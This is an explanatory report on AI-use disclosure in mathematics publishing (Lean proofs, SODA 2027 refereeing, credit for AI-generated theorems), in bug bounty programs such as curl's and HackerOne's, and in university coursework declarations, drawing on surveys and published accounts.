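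Lean checks a proof only against the statement as somebody wrote it in Lean, so a person still has to make sure that the statement is the intended one. For example, the minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists wanted an algorithm for it that makes no random choices, only compares the costs of links, and takes time proportional to the size of the network. If a formal statement assumed that all costs were whole numbers and let the algorithm use their digits, Lean could accept a correct proof of it, but the original problem would remain unsolved, because fast algorithms of that kind have existed since the 1990s. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026), in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, identify the translation between the human and formal versions of a statement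 as the weak point of formal proofs.

A Lean proof also doesn't show who had the idea or whether anyone understands it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a Lean version, but *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) noted the next day that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the 372 proofs, if any. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask an OpenAI model what one central construction was supposed to achieve, and the model combined claims from all over the paper to answer. In mid-November, *Blog posts from 2026* (Karagila, 2026) reported that most mathematicians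 Karagila had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers.

Once experts have confirmed that a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, readers don't have to trust the authors about its proof. A declaration that the authors checked every line of an AI's argument then adds nothing, although it would be valuable in most other fields. But only some of OpenAI's 372 results came with Lean proofs, and a paper without one still depends on human referees.

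### SODA 2027

In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes serving on the program committee that chooses papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. SODA received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 assigned to him, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Six were so obviously bad that he didn't need to send them to outside experts, but the other six were harder to spot. SODA, like most theory conferences, lets its committee decide whether to read beyond the first ten pages. One of the six received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance.

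Another paper was generated entirely by LLMs, and its authors had never read it, as they confirmed in their reply to the reviewers. They were testing whether such a paper could get past human referees, and planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model further.

This is one committee member's experience, and the judgement that a paper was AI-heavy was mostly his own. The numbers fit his suggestion that LLM-written papers caused the surge. If submissions were 50% above expectations, a third of them were surplus, which is close to the 29% of his pile (12 of 42 papers) judged AI-heavy. But even if his pile was a random sample, the share across the conference could have been between about 17% and 44%. The deadline coincided with the public release of GPT-5.6, so most of these papers probably came from older models. Better models may produce fewer hollow proofs, but those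 that remain may take referees longer to dismiss.

SODA required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says the rule looked sensible but was so vague and full of loopholes that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few of those who disclosed AI use gave enough detail to help a reviewer. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM), which co-sponsors SODA, has stronger powers over its journals and books. According to BioRender's summary of SIAM's policy, SIAM can respond to egregious misrepresentation by limiting future submissions and notifying the author's institution.

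Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and researchers to take it seriously as part of their work. He argues that authors who are unsure how much to disclose should give more detail than necessary. Mathematicians have had little practice at this because proof protected them from the failed replications that troubled psychology and medicine, so they never had to make research ethics central to their training. He opens his own essay by declaring that he wrote all the text himself and used GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks such as finding legal precedents and recalling words when he could remember only their definitions.

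A clearer rule would not have stopped the authors who never read their paper, since they were trying to fool the referees, but it would have given the committee a simple reason to reject the paper once the authors admitted what they had done. For the paper with hollow proofs, requiring a Lean proof would have worked better than any declaration, because nobody can write a valid Lean proof of a missing argument. Alper and colleagues recommend formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", partly to make reviewing easier.

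### How much detail mathematicians must give

Other rules in the field differ mostly in how much they leave to the author's judgment. ITCS, another theory conference, follows the policy of the 2026 FOCS conference, under which authors disclose AI use that generates or materially affects "substantive content" in a statement at the end of the paper. An author who asked an LLM whether a proof strategy looked promising, and was told yes, could reasonably decide either that this needs disclosing or that it doesn't. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is clearer, requiring authors in the society's journals to declare any AI use, including for generating ideas, performing calculations, and constructing or verifying proofs. ICLR's list of compulsory disclosures for 2027 also includes proof steps.

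De Bie, who counted the AI statements in September's preprints, recommends that authors name the models they used, the theorems or lemmas each model helped with, and whether it explored ideas, proved something or reviewed the argument. "Proofreading" is too vague, because it could mean looking for gaps in a proof or correcting the English. De Bie also wants authors to disclose money from AI companies and early access to their models, which matters when a company may benefit from publicity for a theorem. Springer has told the editors of one journal, where De Bie is on the board, that it will make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

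Some authors may avoid such statements because they sound like a confession that the AI did the thinking. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* (2026) suggests acknowledging routine help plainly, and adding a careful, specific sentence about the AI's intellectual contributions only if it made any. This works well for a literature search but less well for a long collaboration, where one sentence could hardly describe who did what. For example, Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines a proof that emerges after hundreds or thousands of prompts, in which one person chose the problem, steered the search and selected the final argument, while the AI generated the mathematics.

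### The spanning-tree declaration

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to the minimum spanning tree problem described above. The best earlier algorithm without random choices came extremely close. On a network of size *n*, its running time was proportional to

*n × α(n)*

where α(*n*) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor has almost no practical value, but it had been a major open problem for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

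Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote, in a declaration that Aaronson quotes, that their paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They named the model, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, and the effort settings they had used. Their own work was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

This two-sentence declaration covers most of what a Lean proof leaves open. Readers learn that the authors didn't come up with the idea, and that three specialists understand it well enough to have simplified it. Nobody seems to have done that yet for the Unique Games proof, which suggests that verifying and clarifying an AI's argument can be a substantial contribution. The declaration also helps other researchers judge, before they spend two years on an open problem, whether a current model might solve it.

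### Who gets the credit?

Under current rules, the three of them are the only candidates for authorship, even if the ideas were the model's. ITCS, SIAM and the London Mathematical Society accept only human authors. The preprint server arXiv doesn't accept an LLM as an author, as the Morning Star noted in an article about physicists who credited ChatGPT with their paper's key breakthrough. Alper and colleagues want both credit and responsibility to stay with humans, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed their declaration. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers has not endorsed it and objects in particular to the passage on credit and responsibility, according to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*. Gowers has long thought it very likely that mathematics will eventually do without human mathematicians.

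Banning AI authors doesn't settle how much credit the humans deserve. Mathematicians have been arguing about this since the summer on the blog Proofs and Prompts. Giovanni Mongardi took the harshest view in a comment there, which theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted. Mongardi argues that nobody can claim authorship of results in a world where AI proves them. Everyone condemns buying a finished paper, even if the buyer rewrites it and learns its contents. Mongardi sees no way to distinguish this from giving an LLM a known question, understanding the answer and writing it up.

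Mongardi's comparison with a bought paper is fair for an undisclosed proof, since a reader would see the same paper in both cases. But a bought paper is fraudulent mainly because the buyer poses as its source. Khanna, Putterman and Song didn't do this, so the comparison is a better argument for disclosure than against their authorship. Pai argues in *Research after AI* that an author who doesn't disclose an AI's help hasn't robbed the AI of anything, since it has no career and no sense of injustice, but may be "overstating myself", as Pai puts it.

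Lance Fortnow's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) uses a story to explore how little someone can contribute and still count as an author. A professor and a student write a paper together by email, apparently contributing equally, until the professor discovers that the student has mostly been pasting the emails into ChatGPT and returning its answers. Fortnow would remove the student as an author, but admits that publishing the paper under one name would feel strange. The student's mistake was to relay the answers without doing any of the work that requires a mathematician, such as verifying and simplifying a proof.

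Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 but not Theorem A. This is hard to fault as a rule about permission, because the same checks suit a lemma and a main theorem. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find mistakes in a promising argument, then reads it critically. Credit is different because mathematicians remember a paper for its main theorem, so authors should declare which of these results the AI proved.

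Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give credit only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a new concept. Other work would get no credit, even if a person did it by hand. This removes one motive for hiding AI use, since an author would gain nothing by pretending to have done routine steps alone. But credit would then depend on the state of technology, so a new model could reduce the credit for a proof soon after its author finished it. Credit would also be a poor measure of ability, because someone who proves a hard lemma unaided has shown skill even if an LLM could have proved it.

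*A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) instead proposes sorting papers by the AI's role and accepting the best in each class.

| Class | What authors would declare |
|---|---|
| No AI | They used no AI tools |
| AI acknowledged | The AI contributed less than a human co-author would, and less than each author did |
| AI as a coauthor | All authors contributed significantly, with help from the named tools |
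| AI as the main contributor | Which tools they used, and that they understand the paper well enough to present it and answer questions |

The spanning-tree paper would belong in the last class. Sorting papers this way puts honest authors at less of a disadvantage, since those who disclose heavy AI use compete with others who did the same. The scheme's main weakness is the "No AI" class. If it became the most prestigious, authors would be tempted to enter AI-assisted papers in it, and no writing record could prove that they had used no AI. Feige would prefer submissions to carry authors' names, so that authors are accountable for what they declare.

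### If only correctness matters

Some researchers think disclosure misses the point of research. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues that across science a declaration doesn't help a journal check whether the results support the conclusions, and that humans make mistakes too. Turner nevertheless admits to requiring disclosure from students. The case is strongest in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether humans or AI make the discoveries.

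This argument is right for someone who only wants to use a theorem. A programmer who needs a spanning-tree algorithm has no reason to care who invented it. The argument works less well for referees, colleagues and employers, who use papers for other purposes.

Referees have to check that a proof is correct before anyone can rely on it, and that takes time. A SODA reviewer who knew that an LLM had written the proofs after page ten would have had good reason to read them. A Lean proof would save much of this work, but somebody must still decide whether the theorem is new and interesting, and AI makes it easy to produce correct theorems that are neither. Even harmless uses of AI give referees more work. *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) describes a mathematician who devises the strategy and writes every line of the proof, but finishes in half the time because an LLM finds references,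 tests examples and speeds up a program. If everyone worked like this and kept the same hours, referees would have twice as many papers to read. Disclosure can't reduce that number, but it can help referees decide which papers need the closest reading.

Credit matters because it is most of what mathematicians get for a proof. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that someone may spend years on a theorem and directly receive only a line on a CV. The real rewards, such as grants, invitations and tenure, come later and depend on others crediting the author with the work. If some authors claim an AI's ideas as their own, they compete for these rewards with people who came up with their own ideas, and a Lean proof doesn't show who did which.

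Hiring committees also read a publication list as evidence of what a candidate can do, but a correct theorem is weak evidence that the candidate could prove or even explain it. According to *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, authors are expected to understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It also describes how mathematicians who write important papers customarily travel to other universities to explain their results and take questions. Feige's requirement that authors be able to present the paper is therefore among the easiest to test of the declarations proposed for mathematics, because anyone in the audience can ask why a particular lemma is true.

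## Bug bounty programs and AI-assisted vulnerability reports

A security flaw is real or not regardless of who found it, but ruling out a false report can take hours. This work is well documented by the maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on perhaps thirty billion phones, cars and other devices. In 2025, curl adopted a rule requiring reporters to disclose AI use, but its maintainers have since become much less interested in whether a reporter used AI.

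### From submission to payment

Reporters usually send a suspected flaw privately through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which run programs for many organisations. Somebody then triages the report, checking whether it describes a real flaw. If it does, the developers judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning to users. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, writes in *The pressure* that these steps take up almost all his days. Paid programs also reward the reporter for a confirmed flaw. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

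LLMs made vulnerability reports much easier to write but no easier to check. Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If a generated report has a 1% chance of earning $500, it is worth $5 on average to the sender. That may be enough to justify a few minutes' work, even if checking the report takes the curl team a whole day.

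Two false reports from 2023 suggest that disclosing AI use can save maintainers time. In the first, a user claimed that details of a serious flaw had leaked before curl announced it, and mentioned using Bard, then Google's chatbot. Stenberg writes that this made it easier to recognise the claim as nonsense and close the report. The second arrived on 28 December, was neatly written and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then asked the reporter where it was. After several rounds of questions and invented answers, he closed the report that afternoon. He suspects that an LLM wrote the replies, but he can't be sure. The first claim may have been easier to check, so the two cases can't show how much time the mention of Bard saved.

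### curl's disclosure rule and the end of its bounty

On 6 May 2025, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw in curl through HackerOne would have to say whether they had used AI to find it or to write the report. Those who said yes could expect questions testing whether they understood their own report. The project would immediately ban anyone who submitted "AI slop", a common term for careless AI output. Stenberg added that the project had yet to see a valid report made with AI help (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

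In *AI guidelines*, Stenberg (2025) asked curl's contributors to comment on a written policy. As of April 2026, the section on security reports in curl's contribution guide requires reporters to disclose whether they asked an AI tool to look for problems. They must also check carefully that each problem exists and works as the AI claims. The guide advises them to write the report themselves, because generated reports are wordy and often contain invented details. A separate section suggests that people who use AI translation mention it. This disclosure mainly protects them, since maintainers might otherwise mistake their text for slop.

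Other reporters had an incentive to hide their AI use, because admitting it brought extra questions that they otherwise faced only if the team became suspicious. By early July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were recognisable AI slop and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", bad reports that the team often suspected came from AI but couldn't identify as such. An honest declaration would have been most useful for these reports.

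A declaration of AI use could also have led the curl team to underrate a good report. On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which openly uses an AI agent to look for flaws, reported a real vulnerability in curl. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) called it the first report curl had received in which AI seemed to have accurately identified a security problem, though he didn't know how much of the work people had done.

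curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Since April 2019 its bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions had been real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who preferred arguing about a flaw's severity to helping fix it. He hoped that without rewards people would have less reason to invent flaws. He decided against charging reporters a fee, which would have been complicated to collect internationally and might have put off people with real findings.

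### Better reports from March 2026

After a month of taking reports through GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Almost every report showed signs of AI use. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had noticed the same trend.

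It is hard to tell whether ending the rewards caused the improvement, because AI models improved at about the same time. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the surge of AI-driven reports at HackerOne to February, when more advanced models and tools came out. But better models did not get rid of slop everywhere. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, mostly with false or poor findings, and that the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports. This suggests that ending the rewards helped curl, although the programs differ in many other ways.

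In *“ignore the slop”*, Stenberg wrote that slop was "practically gone" by the autumn of 2026. curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, and he believed that every one had involved AI. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* reports that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as during the bounty's entire life. A researcher at Anthropic had used the company's AI scanner to find one of them, which was among the worst in curl for a long time. A project that refused AI-assisted reports would have left its users exposed to that flaw.

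The good reports exhausted curl's maintainers too. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them, while more serious flaws stay private.

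curl's current vulnerability policy, in its version of 27 November 2026, doesn't ask about AI use. It asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. Stenberg noted in April that reporters rarely said which AI tool they had used, adding "really, we don't care". The question curl introduced in 2025 would now get a truthful "yes" from nearly everyone, so the answers could not help the team decide which reports to trust.

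### How many reports must a team read?

If *v* is the share of reports that describe a real vulnerability, a triage team has to read on average

*1 / v*

reports to find one. At 5% valid, that is 20 reports for each real flaw. At 25%, it is four. The number of invalid reports the team must rule out along the way falls even faster, from 19 to three. If each takes 3.5 hours of work, the cost per real flaw falls from about 67 hours to about 11.

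Alex Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that the platform received a record 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, while the share of valid, exploitable findings stayed at roughly 25%. These figures imply about 5,000 more valid reports than in March 2025, but also about 15,000 more invalid ones.

curl's workload also grew even though its reports improved. In mid-2025 it received about two reports a week, of which about one in 20 was real, so it had a vulnerability to fix roughly every ten weeks. In May 2026 it received more than one a day. At seven a week and 15% valid, the team would have to rule out six reports and fix one vulnerability every week.

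A report that fails this test may still describe a bug worth fixing. In an older tally by Stenberg, 64 of 415 reports were vulnerabilities, 77 were mostly ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were neither. In 2026 about 43% of reports have described ordinary bugs, so the share with nothing to fix is probably closer to 40%. The share of valid reports therefore understates how much the reports have improved.

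AI can reduce the work of triage as well as add to it. Lee reports that HackerOne's agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates. If 25% of reports are valid and the agents never close a valid one by mistake, human analysts would read about two reports for each real flaw. HackerOne says the agents match or beat human accuracy on these simpler decisions, and a person reviews any automatically closed report if the reporter comments on it. This safeguard depends on honest reporters being persistent enough to object when their reports are wrongly closed.

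### What the platforms require

Platforms have mostly responded with rules about who is responsible for a report. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* encourages members to use AI responsibly to find flaws, demonstrate them and improve reports, but holds members fully responsible for what they submit. People who operate "hackbots", its term for automated hacking agents, can earn the usual rewards and must make sure the agents follow the rules. Since the summer of 2026, HackerOne has also required people to verify their identity before submitting to a paid program.

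HackerOne may require commercial members to disclose more. Its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* include anyone whom a third party pays to take part in this separate category. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an AI tool for security testing, states that commercial members must say when an agent generated a submission. It also describes penalties for AI misuse that rise from a final warning to a 12-month suspension and then a permanent ban. pwnkit published its account on 6 May, five days before HackerOne's new terms took effect, so the final rules may differ.

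Individual programs can be stricter than the platform. pwnkit examined the policies of 590 HackerOne programs and classed 131 as banning automation, 198 as discouraging or limiting it, 259 as not mentioning it and two as expressly allowing it. The categories are rough because pwnkit assigned them by searching for words such as "automated" and "scanner". A ban on scanning a company's live servers also doesn't necessarily stop a reporter from using an LLM to read open-source code on their own computer.

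Bugcrowd changed its rules after its queues grew by 334% in three weeks. An account with ten consecutive invalid reports now faces a review, and a possible 30-day suspension if the reports came from AI or automation that nobody had properly checked. Ten invalid reports also trigger an identity check. Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts for "submission farming", though their owners can appeal. It believes that some security firms have been sending vague reports from multiple accounts to train AI systems on its triage decisions. The SODA authors who submitted a paper they had never read planned to use their referees' comments in a similar way. A declaration of AI use wouldn't reveal this purpose, since an honest reporter could make the same declaration.

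A few open-source projects require more detail. Django, a tool for building websites, requires reporters to state which AI tools they used and for what, such as analysis or writing the description, and to verify that the flaw is real and reproducible (quoted in Willison, July 2025).

| Project or platform | Disclosure of AI use | Limits on AI and automation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl, 2026 | Required by the contribution guide (April) if AI found the flaw; not mentioned in the vulnerability policy (November) | No long, pasted AI explanations | Explanation in the reporter's own words |
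| Django, July 2025 | Tools used and their purpose | No fabricated code or invented features | A real, reproducible flaw |
| HackerOne, 2026 | Required of commercial members, according to pwnkit | Programs set their own limits | Steps to reproduce and demonstrated impact |
| Bugcrowd, 2026 | Not among the new rules | Bans for submission farming; no automated claiming of common flaws when a program opens without showing their impact | Validation before submission |

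Google's position is less clear. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* repeats a statement by the magazine InfoWorld that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March 2026. It doesn't specify which Google program stopped or whether the restriction covered flaws that a person found and an LLM wrote up. The claim is unconfirmed and too vague to guide anyone reporting a flaw to Google.

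The same article covers HackerOne's pause of the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards for years. HackerOne said AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws beyond what recipients could handle. Privacy Guides found it unclear whether the main problem was bad reports or too many good ones. Disclosing AI use would do little about an excess of good reports, because a project has to fix a real flaw whether or not AI found it.

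### Can a working demonstration replace disclosure?

Many security teams would rather have evidence of a flaw than a declaration of AI use. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg writes that it "rarely matters" to maintainers whether a person or an AI found a flaw. They want to know whether it is real and how serious it is, so he asks for a reproducer, which is code the team can run to see the problem happen. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub tells newcomers to its bounty program to prepare a working proof of concept before they submit.

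This is a strong argument. A reproducer, like a Lean proof, lets people check a claim without trusting whoever made it, and a reporter who invented the flaw will struggle to produce one that works. It also moves much of the work of checking back to the reporter, which a declaration doesn't. If the December 2023 report had needed a working reproducer, Stenberg might not have had to read the code three times.

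A reproducer shows only that a program behaves in a certain way, so someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is a security problem. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproducers. curl's maintainers had asked for the scan and knew that AI had done it. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

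Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw, which partly explains the low share of confirmed vulnerabilities. The maintainers still spent days on the reports, even though they knew the source and had reproducers. They had to judge whether each problem could plausibly harm a user, and many AI findings depend on combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use.

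A working reproducer is also weaker evidence than it used to be that the reporter understands the flaw. Making one was once among the hardest parts of the job, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two", so a reporter may submit one and be unable to answer questions about it. Stenberg therefore wants every report to begin with a short explanation written by a human. He calls it a "reality-check", since people who can't write the explanation don't yet understand the problem well enough to report it. An LLM can write a short explanation too, so follow-up questions remain a better test.

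### What disclosure still adds

Whether AI helped matters much less when a report includes a reproducer, but more specific information can still help with triage. If maintainers know that only five of a scanner's last 45 findings were vulnerabilities, they can judge how urgently to read the next batch. Naming the tool might also help identify duplicates, which Lee says are common in open-source programs because several people run AI tools on the same code. A statement of what a person checked would be most useful, for example that they ran the reproducer on the latest version and confirmed that the documentation doesn't already warn about the behaviour.

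Reporters will hide AI use if admitting it sends their reports to the back of the queue. HackerOne avoids this because it sorts reports by severity and the reporter's record, which reporters can't change by hiding AI use.

Disclosure could also help reduce the risk from unfixed flaws. A reporter who pastes the details into an outside AI service gives another company a copy, which it may store. For its own tools, HackerOne (2026) promises not to train models on confidential data from customers or researchers, and says its AI partners don't keep the data once a task is complete. Those promises don't cover other chatbots a reporter may have used before submitting. If the reporter names the service, the security team can find out how long it keeps conversations and perhaps release the fix sooner.

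The risk of leaks through AI services matters most for serious flaws and for companies' private code. curl now discusses less serious flaws in public, and Stenberg assumes that other people with capable AI models would soon have found many of them. Declaring AI use can't undo a leak, so a program that worries about leaks would do better to say in advance which AI services reporters may use.

Finally, disclosure affects what a reporter's reputation score means. HackerOne lowers this score when a program closes a report as not applicable. Stenberg thought this hardly deterred newcomers, who could open another account, though HackerOne's identity checks should now make that harder. Some programs use these scores to decide who may report. After Node.js received over 30 reports in a month, its *HackerOne signal requirement* set a minimum of 1.0 on Signal, a HackerOne score based on the validity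 of past reports. Newcomers can still submit a limited number of reports.

A good reputation score may be equally useful for deciding which report to read next whether it comes from a skilled person or from a good AI agent whose output somebody checks carefully, since the account's past reports were reliable in both cases. The score becomes misleading if the reporter switches to a worse agent or stops checking its findings, because it still reflects the earlier reports. The score is also weaker evidence of what the account's owner can do unaided. An identity check can confirm who owns the account, but not how much of the work was theirs, which only the owner can say.

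## Student declarations and university assessment

A university needs to know what a student could have done alone, as a bug bounty program does not, because its marks are supposed to show what each student has learned. Students do most coursework at home, where nobody sees what help they have, so many universities ask students to declare any AI use with each essay or report.

### What students have to declare

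Some teachers want a record of every exchange with an AI tool. Maguire, English and colleagues (2025), in *Themes in the Declared Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Assessment*, describe trying this in a digital forensics course that the University of Glasgow ran with the Singapore Institute of Technology. The course had more than 140 students, who worked in teams and could use AI as they liked. For each exchange, teams had to name the tool, explain why they had used it, and copy out the prompt and the output. One team had asked an AI to turn its notes into paragraphs, and another had asked whether a section deserved an A under the marking criteria.

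Other forms are closer to a signed promise. Students who complete the form in Better Start Approach's *Declaration of Use for Generative AI in Assessments* confirm that they wrote the document themselves. They also accept responsibility for any invented references or factual errors introduced by AI tools, including assistants built into ordinary programs.

Universities also differ in which AI uses students must declare and how they treat a missing declaration. The University of Cambridge's *Template declaration of the use of generative artificial intelligence* states that students commit academic misconduct if they present unacknowledged AI-generated content as their own in work that counts towards a result, unless the assignment instructions explicitly allow it. Cambridge departments and faculties decide how students should acknowledge permitted uses. A Royal Holloway student guide by Gill-Simmen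 and Shüler (2025) sets the same declaration threshold for everybody, which is any use beyond basic grammar or spelling. King's College London warns that its non-academic misconduct policy may also apply if students misrepresent their AI use, so a false declaration could be an offence in itself.

The marker usually sees the declaration, since it comes on the cover sheet or in an appendix. Declaring a permitted use shouldn't lower the mark, but some teachers treat the quality of the declaration as a marking criterion. LSE's *Analytical Report AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* found no significant difference in grades between students in two courses who declared AI use and those who declared none. This is only mildly reassuring, because the second group may have included students who used AI without declaring it, and the comparison can't show what mark the same essay would have received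 without its declaration.

Penalties for misconduct can be severe. Imperial College London's *Use of AI in Academic Misconduct Cases* lists 4 cases in 2023/24 and 14 in 2024/25, of which the university found 12 proven. One student got an informal reprimand, two could resubmit the assignment for a capped mark, five received zero for the whole module, three received zero for the whole year, and one was expelled. The table doesn't show how many of them had made a false declaration, and it probably leaves out many minor cases that departments settled themselves.

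### 74% of which students?

The best-known figure on student declarations comes from a 2024 study by Chahna Gonsalves at King's Business School, part of King's College London. It found a 74% rate of non-compliance with the school's compulsory AI declaration, but accounts differ on which students this covers. Kohli, who interviewed Gonsalves, reports in *Disclosure or Disarray?* that 74% of the students who had used AI did not declare it. Loughborough University's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026) describes the figure as 74% of students, without limiting it to those who had used AI.

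The two accounts describe different groups of students. Suppose that 60 of 100 students used AI. By Kohli's account, about 44 of them did not declare it and about 16 did. If instead 74 of all 100 students declared nothing, at least 14 of those 74 had used no AI. Kohli's version is more likely to be right, because it comes from a conversation with the researcher and because only a student who used AI can fail to declare it. Gonsalves also told Kohli that universities had "no real mechanism to verify disclosure" and that students had no compelling reason to be truthful.

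In the Glasgow course, by contrast, 29 of 37 teams declared AI use. Maguire and colleagues assumed the other eight had used none, but nobody checked. Even if all eight had used AI secretly, 78% of teams would have declared their use, compared with 26% of AI users at King's. The Glasgow teachers had explicitly told students they could use AI, and a team of three or four may find it harder to keep a secret than one person.

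Later evidence confirms that students often don't disclose their use of AI. *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 97 college students who used chatbots in their academic work. Nine always disclosed this, nine never did, and 79 sometimes did. Only 18 of the 97 said their courses forbade AI, so at least 70 of the 88 who didn't always disclose were not under a clear ban and weren't simply hiding that they had broken one.

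PhD students also rarely disclose AI use. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran the AI detector Pangram on the abstracts of about 226,000 American dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It flagged none from before 2023 but 29% of those filed in 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use. Even if the detector had flagged all of those, about five out of six flagged dissertations would have contained no disclosure. Many of those students may not have broken a rule, because Gross and colleagues found few universities with an AI policy that explicitly covered dissertations.

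### Nothing to declare, or something to hide

Students who don't declare AI use fall into two groups. Some think they have nothing to declare, because they regard the AI as a tool like a spelling checker or don't realise the rule covers what they did. Others know they should declare it but choose not to. Clearer instructions could help the first group but would make little difference to the second.

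Both groups seem to be large. Adnin and colleagues surveyed 88 students who didn't always disclose their AI use and could give several reasons for this: 54% feared that others would judge them, 44% feared a penalty, 39% wanted an advantage over their classmates and 37% felt they had cheated. More than 60% of all respondents altered AI answers so that they wouldn't look AI-generated. These students volunteered through mailing lists, chat channels and friends, so the percentages may not hold for students in general. In a YouGov poll reported in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, between 41% and 58% of students who had used AI to create graded work called that use unacceptable, depending on how they had used it.

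The best evidence of honest confusion comes from *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025). Of 1,484 British undergraduates, 85% agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI. But when Newton asked some of them to describe how they had cheated, their answers differed on what counted as cheating. One student had ChatGPT write an essay plan and didn't consider this cheating, while another had asked an AI questions when stuck and did consider it cheating. A dyslexic student had used AI to turn their own notes into a first draft, after lecturers offered too little support, and called it cheating "by technicality". If a declaration asked only whether they had used AI improperly, the first student would answer "no" and the other two "yes".

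The largest recent British survey suggests that most students try to follow a clear ban. Researchers led by Stephen Gow asked more than 6,000 students at seven universities about AI, and Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reported the results in July. About a third didn't use AI for their studies. Of those who did, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, and 5.2% admitted using it always or most of the time when they knew it was forbidden. More than a quarter of users gave neither answer, perhaps because they broke the rules only occasionally. The survey didn't measure whether students declared permitted uses. It also relied on direct questions, which students who break the rules have a reason to answer falsely.

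### How to count cheats without a confession

A list experiment is a survey designed so that nobody has to admit anything. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 200 students into two groups of 100. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "winter is my favourite season". The second group sees the same three and a fourth, "I used AI to cheat in the last 12 months". Nobody says which statements are true, only how many. If the first group's answers add up to 150 and the second group's to 172, the averages are 1.50 and 1.72, so

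*estimated share who cheated = 1.72 − 1.50 = 22%*

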